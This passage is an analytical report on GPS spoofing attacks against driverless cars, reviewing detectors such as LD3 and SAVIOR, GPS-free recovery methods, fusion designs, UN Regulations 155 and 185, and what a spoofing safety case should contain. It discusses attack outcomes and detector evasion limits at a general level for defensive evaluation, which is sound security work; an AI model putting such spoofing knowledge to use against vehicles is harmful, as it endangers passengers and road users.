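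The team tested LD3 with 562 FusionRipper attacks on four recorded drives from the KAIST dataset. LD3 detected all of them and raised no false alarms. No attack pushed the car 1.3 metres off centre on local roads or 1.9 metres on highways, the researchers' thresholds for a successful attack. In four cases the car briefly crossed a lane line, about 0.7 metres from its centred position, but it always stopped within its lane.

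The team also tried braking without correcting the steering, which is similar to Apollo's emergency stop. On one highway drive, more than 75% of the attacks still succeeded, even though the detector had caught every one. During the seven seconds of braking, the controller kept following a position estimate that was becoming less accurate.

These are strong results, but they don't establish how often LD3 would raise a false alarm. The researchers chose the detector's settings on the same four drives and allowed for the biggest normal disagreement, so it was bound to avoid false alarms there. They also left out intersections. The 562 attacks started at successive moments on the same drives, so they overlap heavily. On the local drives, the car averaged only 3.8 metres per second when the alarm came, and it could stop in under two metres.

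The distances at which LD3 detected the attacks also look too favourable. A car in a recording can't respond to an attack, so the researchers simulated its movement by shifting the camera's measurement in the opposite direction to the position error. But they left the fused position displaced by the full error, so the two positions differed by about twice the error, when in a moving car they would differ only by the error. In one example, the alarm came at a deviation of only 0.36 metres, although a disagreement has to exceed 0.6 metres to add anything to the running sum. On a real road, the localization error would probably have to reach 0.6 or 0.7 metres before the alarm came.

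The team also recorded a 25-kilometre drive at night and added position errors from an earlier attack. LD3 detected the error in all 98 attacked segments, raised no alarm in the 98 matching normal segments, and stopped the car an average of 17 centimetres off centre. This is good evidence that darkness alone doesn't prevent lane detection from working. But 25 kilometres is far too little driving to show that a fleet could tolerate the false alarms, especially when each one stops a car in traffic.

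### Results when the car can respond

The researchers ran all of Apollo's modules in a driving simulator and let the car respond to the false position. They tested four scenarios on three roads, driving the first road at two speeds, and ran each defence ten times in each scenario. The speeds below come from the project's website, and the deviations are the average maximum distances from the lane centre.

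| Road and top speed | Distance to the lane line | LD3 | Braking only | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 72 km/h | 0.83 m | 0.47 m | 1.69 m | 7.94 m |
| Straight road, 97 km/h | 0.83 m | 0.69 m | 1.64 m | 7.93 m |
| Straight city street, 64 km/h | 1.00 m | 0.67 m | 1.02 m | 1.84 m |
| Curved city street, 60 km/h | 0.75 m | 0.43 m | 0.90 m | 0.97 m |

With LD3, the car stopped in its lane every time. With braking only, it hit a curb or lane divider on the city streets. Without a defence, it left the road or hit something in all four scenarios. These tests avoid the doubling problem because the camera's view changed as the car moved. But the simulator had no LiDAR map, so the researchers added errors directly to the true position and Apollo's fusion filter didn't run.

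The researchers then tested a development vehicle running Autoware in a 3.5-metre-wide lane marked out in a parking lot. They drove it at 2 and 4 metres per second and inserted the false position in software. Without LD3, the vehicle drifted more than two metres, and someone had to stop it by remote control before it hit the curb. With LD3, its largest deviation averaged 0.27 metres at the lower speed and 0.36 metres at the higher one, and it stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. The team ran the attacked tests with LD3 three times.

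This mainly tested the steering and the stop. Autoware's lane detector couldn't give distances in metres, so the researchers calculated the lane-line positions from the map and the vehicle's correct position, which excluded camera errors from the test. At 4 metres per second, the vehicle also needs only about three metres to stop, compared with 93 metres at highway speed.

The two versions of the paper differ on how far the vehicle had moved when the alarm went off. The longer version gives 2 centimetres at the lower speed and 7 centimetres at the higher speed, while the conference version gives about half a metre. Both report the same final result.

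### Predicting the car's motion from its controls

A detector can also check a position by predicting where the car should be. SAVIOR, a detector designed for drones and small ground robots, uses a physical model to calculate the vehicle's movement from its steering and throttle commands. It compares the result with GPS and adds up the differences, much as LD3 does. The UC Irvine team adapted it to cars and found it only slightly better than random guessing.

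The main difficulty is the precision a car needs. On one local drive with many turns, the model's predicted position was off by an average of 1.08 metres after one second, more than three times the distance from the car to the lane line on a narrow local road. Drones and rovers usually have more space around them, so their detectors can be set to trigger only when the error reaches many metres.

Speed makes the prediction harder. In the simplest model, a small error in the steering angle, ε, produces a sideways error of about

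v²εt²/(2L)

after *t* seconds, where L is the distance between the front and rear axles and ε is in radians. For an error of a tenth of a degree and an axle distance of 2.8 metres, the prediction is off by less than a centimetre after one second at 5 metres per second. At 25 metres per second, it is off by 19 centimetres after one second and 78 after two. Tyre grip, wind and sloping roads add further errors.

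The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SAVIOR. The KAIST recordings contain no steering or throttle commands, so the researchers reconstructed them by replaying the drives through Apollo. They also tried a dataset with the original commands and an obvious GPS attack, but the results were still poor. A better vehicle model might improve the results, and the team suggests LD3 could then use it as an additional check.

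### Missing lines and attacks on the camera

LD3 needs lane lines, so it switches itself off where the map shows none, such as at intersections. The researchers examined 1,813 attack starting points and found that only 15 attacks (0.8%) reached their goal on unmarked road. They argue that an attacker can't reliably choose such places, because take-over depends on sensor errors that the attacker can't observe. This argument is reasonable for well-marked roads, but a taxi that serves many unmarked streets would have much less protection.

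A detector can keep its earlier evidence when a measurement is missing. When the accumulating GPS detector by Sabir and colleagues has no valid comparison, it adds nothing to its running total, but it keeps that total or lets it fade gradually. LD3 could do something similar across an intersection, though it still couldn't detect a new error until the lane lines reappeared.

Lane lines also don't identify the lane. If the fused position is wrong by exactly one lane width, the map places the car in the centre of the next lane, while the camera shows it centred in its actual lane. LD3 would find no disagreement, so it has to catch the error while it is still growing.

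The team calculated how far an ideal attacker could move the car without triggering LD3's alarm. With a perfect camera measurement, the limit was 0.7 metres. If the camera's error was unusually large and hid part of the deviation, the limit rose to 1.14 metres on the local drives and 1.29 metres on the highways. These distances are below the team's thresholds for a successful attack, so LD3 limits the possible harm, but they are still enough to put the car across a lane line.

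Simultaneous attacks on GPS and the camera could in principle defeat LD3 completely. A separate survey of sensors' out-of-band vulnerabilities, also titled *SoK*, points out that all cross-checking between sensors assumes some of them are still trustworthy. The UC Irvine team hasn't tested a combined attack but considers it impractical today, because the known attacks on lane detection use patterns placed on the road beforehand and nobody can predict exactly where a GPS attack will succeed.

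They did test an attack on lane detection alone, using simulated deviations from an earlier road-patch study. The penalty rule reduced the car's largest deviation during the stop to an average of 8 centimetres. But the attack still made the car stop, so adding the camera check gives an attacker a second way to interrupt the service.

The map can also help check the camera. In *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, Sato, Wang and colleagues compared the shape of the detected lane with the road's shape on an ordinary online map. Their detector caught 89% of simulated attacks on lane detection but also flagged 12% of normal camera frames, far too many for the car to stop each time. The detector uses GPS to find the right place on the map, so it would protect less well if GPS were false too.

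### The cost of stopping

Stopping in a lane is safer than drifting out of it, but other drivers still have to avoid the car. The UC Irvine team argues that a collision is unlikely if the vehicle behind keeps a safe distance. At the highway speed in their tests, a following driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the car ahead needs a gap of at least 55 metres. A driver who brakes harder, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 19 metres. Gentle braking by the driverless car therefore helps, but it also gives the false position more time to affect the steering. The stopped car also remains an obstacle to later traffic.

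Even if a perfect detector kept an attacker from driving the car off the road, the attacker could still strand its passengers and block a lane by triggering a stop. The car can't set off again as soon as the alarm ends, because its filter may still hold the false position and the spoofing may continue. It first has to find its position again from sources the operator has reason to trust. A remote assistant could help by identifying the car's surroundings from its cameras, but that takes time, and one assistant could handle only a few cars at once.

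LD3 limits this loss of service by ignoring spoofing that doesn't affect the fused position. Stopping the car at every sign of false GPS would give an attacker a much easier way to halt it.

### Continuing without GPS

A car that could find its position without GPS might not have to stop in traffic. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes stopping in the lane as only a partial solution, because it does not use the car's other sensors to restore its position.

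One system compares the car's sideways position from GPS and the map with its sideways position from the camera. An LSTM, a type of neural network with memory, learns how the difference normally varies and predicts its next value. If the actual difference is too far from the prediction, the system treats GPS as under attack and stops using it. It detected a constant GPS error at once and a gradually growing one after 0.6 seconds.

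The car then continues using its IMU, camera and map. The IMU predicts the next position, and an unscented Kalman filter represents the uncertainty with five possible positions around it. For each position, the software uses the map to calculate how far away the lane line should be. It then compares these distances with the camera's measurement and corrects the predicted position.

| Test | Position error with false GPS | Position error after recovery |
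|---|---|---|
| Idealised simulator | 2.16 m | 0.03 m |
| Carla driving simulator | 4.79 m | 0.36 m |
| Real recordings (nuScenes) | 2.91 m | 0.31 m |

The improvement is large, but the original system combined GPS only with an IMU, so the results don't show how much the method would add to a system such as Apollo, which also has a LiDAR locator. The figures for the real recordings are also inconsistent, because the overall error is slightly smaller than the error along one of the two axes.

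A camera corrects the car's sideways position much better than its position along the road, because a straight lane line looks the same at every point. If the measured speed is 1% too high at 15 metres per second, the estimated position moves ahead of the car by 1.5 metres every ten seconds. That may be acceptable while the car drives to a nearby shoulder, but the car could soon misjudge a stop line or the start of a turn. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* warns that matching camera images to a map becomes much less reliable when the light, weather or season changes the scene.

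In a later paper, *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation Against GPS Spoofing Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that their recovery method also works when the car steers by the restored position. They tested it in the Carla simulator and on a real driving dataset, so the evidence still doesn't include a physical car recovering on the road.

A combined design could use the recovered position to reach a safer stopping place, and stop in the lane only if the camera and map also became unreliable. The car would drive longer without a fully trusted position, so its designers would have to show that this was less dangerous than stopping at once.

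### Limiting the influence of any one source

LD3 acts after false GPS data has taken over the filter's estimate. A different fusion design might prevent this by limiting how far any one source can move the estimate. The survey of out-of-band vulnerabilities describes the weakness as a dominant sensor, one that determines the fused result by itself. It reports the same problem in devices that combine a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetic compass to measure a vehicle's orientation. According to *SoK*, the review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, a false measurement passes through fusion only if it dominates the other sources.

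Designers could reduce this dominance by using the middle value of three independent measurements. If LiDAR puts the car in the centre of its lane, the camera puts it 0.1 metres to the left and GPS puts it 2 metres to the left, the average is 0.7 metres but the middle value is 0.1. However large the GPS error becomes, it can't move the result outside the range of the other two measurements. But this works only while both LiDAR and the camera are reliable. Apollo's LiDAR locator also starts its search from the fused position, so its designers would first have to make the locator independent of that position.

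A fixed limit on the weight of GPS would be simpler, but it would also reduce the influence of correct GPS data when the LiDAR map is out of date, so designers would prefer a limit that changes with the evidence. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, finds that most fusion systems still assume fixed or rule-of-thumb confidence in each sensor, even though sensor reliability varies greatly with the surroundings. It calls for research on monitoring sensor quality and adjusting the weights as conditions change. LD3's penalty rule is an early example of this, but it operates only during the few seconds when the car is stopping.

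## Are driverless services exposed today, and what must their makers show?

A driverless taxi is exposed to GPS spoofing only if GPS influences something the car acts on. The published experiments can't show how the cars now carrying passengers would behave, because that depends on details only the operators know and on what regulators make them prove.

### How cars in service use GPS

Waymo (2020) wrote in a safety report that its cars compare stored maps with live sensor data "rather than rely on GPS". Its current website describes the same method, but with the wording "instead of relying solely on external data such as GPS". Read literally, only the newer wording gives GPS a role, though Waymo may just have changed the phrasing.

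Map matching is central to how Waymo's cars find their position, which should make them much harder to mislead than a car that follows GPS directly. But Apollo also matches laser scans to a map throughout a drive, and false GPS could still take over its position estimate. Waymo's descriptions leave out how much weight its cars give GPS and what they do when it conflicts with the map.

Waymo's cars also have two inertial systems that check each other, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. This protects against a broken sensor but doesn't provide an independent estimate of the car's position on the map, because both systems only measure motion.

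Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, has a closer connection to the experiments, since Zhang and colleagues report that the Apollo software kept its fusion module through version 10.0. However, the taxis may not run the software as released. Baidu could have changed the filter's settings, added a lane-line check or fitted a receiver that rejects false signals. Baidu has a strong reason to test its taxis, but the experiments don't establish that the taxis are vulnerable.

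Some driverless buses use satellite positioning more openly. *NAVISP-EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (2026), a study for the European Space Agency led by the Greek engineering company KENOTOM, lists their typical technology as sensor fusion, RTK (high-precision satellite positioning) and machine learning. Its examples include Baidu's Apolong and WeRide's Robobus.

Using GPS is not the same as being vulnerable to spoofing, because a false signal can only affect the functions that depend on it.

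| What the car uses GPS for | What a false signal could do |
|---|---|
| One input to the fused position | Move the estimate, by an amount that depends on the filter |
| The starting position only | Make the LiDAR locator search the wrong part of the map |
| A check on the other sensors | Cause a needless alarm or stop |
| The route and the permitted area | Cause a wrong turn or take the car outside its area |
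| A clock for the sensors | Make the software combine measurements from different moments |

Mendes and Margreiter (2025), in *Robust GNSS Systems for Automated Mobility*, a white paper from the German testing company IABG, point out that satellite signals also supply the time that keeps a car's sensors synchronised. They warn that errors of a few microseconds can be dangerous. That seems too strict for combining sensor data, since a car at 30 metres per second moves only 0.03 millimetres in a microsecond. A mismatch of a tenth of a second between two sensors would matter far more, because the car moves three metres in that time. If every sensor follows the same wrong clock, much of the error cancels out.

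An outsider comparing Waymo with Apollo Go, Zoox, Aurora or Tesla would need to know which of these functions depend on GPS in each company's cars, and how far a false signal could move the position used for steering. A general statement that a car does or doesn't rely on GPS is not enough.

### The 2020 warning

Before publishing their study, Shen and colleagues contacted 29 companies developing or testing driverless cars. Shen reported that 17 had started investigating and one was working on a fix.

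More than half of the companies looked into the warning. The figures don't show how many had vulnerable cars, because an investigation could have found a company's design safe. The figures also date from around the time of publication, so they don't cover anything the companies did later.

Shen also recommended that companies keep safety drivers in their cars for the time being because the attack is so severe. Waymo now carries passengers without safety drivers. It may have found that its own system doesn't have the weakness, or fixed it, but the disclosure figures can't show whether it did either.

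### Interference on the road

GPS interference is common on roads, though much of it is jamming rather than spoofing. Mendes and Margreiter cite a European project, STRIKE-3, that recorded more than 450,000 interference events, most of them caused by "privacy protection devices". Truck drivers often use these jammers to avoid being tracked, and the signals also disrupt receivers in nearby vehicles. The figure comes from a 2019 source and isn't a rate per vehicle or per kilometre, so operators can't use it to estimate how often their cars will encounter interference.

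Evidence of harm to automated vehicles is weaker. Mendes and Margreiter write that field experiments by the University of Texas and the University of the Bundeswehr Munich caused Level 2 cars to change lanes abruptly, brake unexpectedly and lose navigation. But their two references are to a software tool for analysing satellite positioning and to the detector study by Clements and colleagues, which tested simulated attacks on recorded drives. Neither looks like a good source for such a serious claim. Even if the claim is right, it concerns cars with a driver, many of which lack the LiDAR map matching of a Level 4 system.

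In the American cargo thefts that RNTF publicised, false positions on highways misled the people tracking the freight. None of these accounts describes interference disrupting a driverless service. This is only mildly reassuring, because an operator might not recognise interference unless it kept the receiver's data and examined it after an unexplained stop or swerve.

Crash reporting has the same limitation, because a report can identify spoofing only if someone has investigated that possibility. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its incident-reporting requirements for automated driving systems, with changes meant to reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information.

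### UN Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on vehicle cybersecurity, is the international rule that deals most directly with spoofing. It comes from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. Where the regulation applies, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system and must assess the risks to each type of vehicle before that type can be approved.

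The manufacturer must consider every threat listed in an annex, including the spoofing of "GNSS messages", so its assessment has to cover GPS spoofing. The annex's countermeasure is that the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives.

This suits a digitally signed message better than a positioning signal. Galileo's authentication service, for instance, doesn't detect genuine signals that someone has rebroadcast with a delay. The regulation addresses such gaps in principle by requiring the manufacturer to add another protection if the listed one isn't sufficient.

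GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a dispute over cryptographic authentication of satellite signals at a UN working party in January 2023. SAE International's expert argued that the rules shouldn't give this countermeasure as an example until production vehicles widely used it. The British expert replied that the regulation didn't mandate any technology. SAE's expert agreed, but said that an example could become a requirement in practice and that this had already happened to one supplier.

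The American expert added that the method wasn't yet available and that other technology could work as well. In June 2023, governments adopted an amendment to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing threats, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The current text still lists GNSS messages and the same countermeasure. The availability objection is weaker since Galileo's service began in 2025, but the point about alternatives still holds. A check on the fused position could protect a car against rebroadcast signals that pass authentication.

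Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to test whether its security measures work, and the approval authority to test a vehicle to verify that the documented measures are in place. But it doesn't prescribe a spoofing test of the fused position or limit how far false GPS signals may shift that position.

The authority tests only a sample of the measures and focuses on risks that the assessment rates as high, so the weakness in sensor fusion could go untested. A manufacturer that assumes LiDAR will correct any GPS error may rate spoofing as a low risk, which gives the authority less reason to test for it. An assessor could challenge that rating, because the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how the parts of a vehicle interact.

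### The engineering standards

Regulation 155 gives three standards as examples of what assessors should know about. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but doesn't perform well enough, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity.

GPS spoofing of a fused system is an attack, so it belongs under the cybersecurity standard. It also resembles the hazards in ISO 21448, because the filter's design turns the false signal into a dangerous position even when the receiver and filter both work as intended.

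If separate teams apply the standards, the security team may focus on protecting the receiver while the safety team counts LiDAR as a backup. Both teams might then fail to test whether the filter will reject the LiDAR data. The standards mainly set out processes for finding and reducing risks, so a manufacturer would test for this only if its own analysis found the problem.

### The new rules for automated driving

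The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One set became UN Regulation 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes as covering cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a separate treaty that the United States has joined.

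Both rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Manufacturers must also record safety data, report serious occurrences and show that their simulations and track tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules depend more on this approach than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

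These descriptions don't mention a spoofing test of the fused position, and the general approach makes a prescribed one unlikely. There are good reasons not to prescribe one, since a fixed test could soon become outdated and a manufacturer could tune its filter to pass it while leaving the filter weak against other attacks. But without a test, much depends on whether the assessor asks the right questions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA supports the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

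The requirement for credible tests could be especially useful here. A manufacturer that inserts false positions into its software, as the academic researchers did, would have to show that those positions represent what its receiver produces when it picks up false signals.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to widen one type of reportable incident. It would cover any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, rather than only a compromised unit. Spoofing fits the wider definition better, because it can mislead a car without anyone breaking into its computers.

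The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The latest consolidated version dates from March 2026.

The United States doesn't use UN type approval, so American robotaxis don't need approval under Regulation 155. It did help develop the new Global Technical Regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the treaty is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline and give its reasons. The UN vote alone therefore doesn't impose new duties on Waymo's American service. NHTSA asked for comments on technical feasibility, conflicts with existing US standards and effects on innovation.

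In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working party that the country's national regulation was based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). That brief statement doesn't settle whether China will require spoofing tests, a question that matters particularly for Baidu.

### What the European Space Agency studies add

Two 2026 studies for the European Space Agency cover more than accuracy. In one, Säger and colleagues assessed positioning for 24 still-maturing uses, from valet parking to firefighting robots, and found that the main gaps were in availability, robustness and verification, "not accuracy alone".

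Availability means that positioning works throughout the operational design domain, including in tunnels and poor weather. Verification means being able to show with sufficient evidence that the system is safe. A system can do well on one property and badly on another. For example, a LiDAR locator might be available on every street in a city while the fused position is not robust against false GPS.

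The study also scored groups of gaps, counting scores from 1.5 to 2.5 as strong constraints. Economic deployment averaged 1.86 and technical performance 1.57. The researchers conclude that deployment at scale is the larger problem, but both scores are in the same band and depend on the team's judgements. RNTF's *ESA study* (2026) interprets the deployment gap as a matter of size, weight, power and cost. These factors also affect protection against spoofing, since direction-finding antennas and newer receivers make a car more expensive.

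Redundancy was rated a smaller gap, which is understandable if redundancy means having several sensors, since driverless cars generally have them. But the take-over effect shows that the number of sensors doesn't measure how well a system resists spoofing.

In the second study, KENOTOM classes positioning as critical for robotaxis, meaning that its loss or degradation may force the car into a fallback. The car needs its position to know whether it is inside its permitted area and when it has to stop. Positioning here includes LiDAR, maps and inertial sensors, so the classification doesn't mean that robotaxis depend critically on GPS.

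KENOTOM also adds a time limit to integrity. The system must detect and flag a misleading position early enough for the driving software to respond, for example before the car leaves the road.

### Testing with real signals

The experiments on Apollo left out the radio link, and Mendes and Margreiter describe a way to include it. IABG can transmit jamming and spoofing signals on its test campus in Ottobrunn, near Munich, with authorisation from the German network regulator.

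LiDAR scanners around the site measure each vehicle's true path to within two centimetres. The scanners are separate from the vehicle, so false GPS signals can't affect this reference measurement. IABG stores the sensor data, vehicle states and interference in a digital copy of the test, which it calls an Experimental Twin. Engineers can then repeat the test in software with different settings, without transmitting the interference again.

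Sensor data from a recorded drive doesn't change when the car would have steered differently, so engineers would need to simulate new data or repeat some of the tests outdoors.

IABG reports that combining satellite positioning, IMU and LiDAR kept the position error below two metres in all its test scenarios, even when satellite positioning failed completely for up to 20 seconds. That is useful for keeping an approximate position, but two metres is almost seven times the 0.29 metres that Reid and colleagues allow on local streets. An outage is also easier for a filter to handle than a plausible false position, and IABG's white paper doesn't include how often spoofing caused a take-over.

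The method is therefore more useful than the published results. A manufacturer could use it to test its receiver, filter and controller together, with the normal defences switched on. The test would show whether the receiver accepts the false signals, how far the fused position moves, and whether the car responds in time.

### What a convincing safety case would contain

*Building a credible case for safety*, by Waymo engineers Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, offers the company's approach to safety cases as a blueprint for other developers. For GPS spoofing, the central claim should be about the largest error the system can fail to flag. Even Waymo's 200 million miles of ordinary driving can't support that claim, because an attacker would look for the worst case.

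The company would need to look for that error under difficult conditions, including weak LiDAR matching, outdated maps, heavy rain, hard braking and sharp turns. The projects that Säger's team proposed include a national framework for testing positioning in heavy rain and low visibility, according to ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-115 bis* (2026).

The company should then compare the error with the space in the lane. A simple and cautious condition is

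u + g + s ≤ (L − C)/2

where u is the largest deviation that can occur before the alarm, g the extra deviation before the car stops following the false position, and s the largest additional steering error during the stop. As before, L is the width of the lane and C the width of the car. The condition is cautious because a car that steers back towards the lane centre won't usually suffer all three at their worst.

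On a narrow local road, the right-hand side is 0.295 metres. If u is 0.15 metres and s is 0.10, only 4.5 centimetres remain for g. LD3, the lane-line check from UC Irvine, ignored disagreements of up to 0.6 metres. That tolerance leaves less than 15 centimetres for everything else in a 3.6-metre highway lane, and it exceeds the entire 0.295 metres available on the narrow local road. A company could respond by improving the detector or keeping its cars off such roads.

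As with position error, the safety case should give the longest time to alarm and the share of attacks missed, since a short average could hide a few dangerous failures. It should also give the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving.

The company should show how the car stops at its top permitted speed, on bends, and where lane markings are missing. The tests should continue after the false signals end, to show that the car doesn't set off again with a false position still in its filter.

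Companies can't test every combination of conditions outdoors. They could use a limited number of authorised tests with real signals to check whether their simulation is accurate, then run many more cases in software. If 300 independent tests produce no failures, a company can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. Three hundred overlapping attempts on the same road would be much weaker evidence.

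Even a good result applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Nobody knows how often spoofers will target driverless cars, so these tests can't establish a rate such as one localization failure in 100 million hours. A more defensible claim would state what the attacker can do, the conditions on the road and the largest deviation that could result.

The company would also need to repeat the relevant tests when it changes its receiver, filter or maps. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and to report at least once a year on whether their protections still work.

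Publishing every result could help an attacker find the weakest stretches of road. Regulation 155 lets manufacturers share sensitive design information confidentially with the approval authority. A company could give the authority the full results and publish the number of tests, the worst deviation and the false-alarm rate, but not the locations or signal settings.
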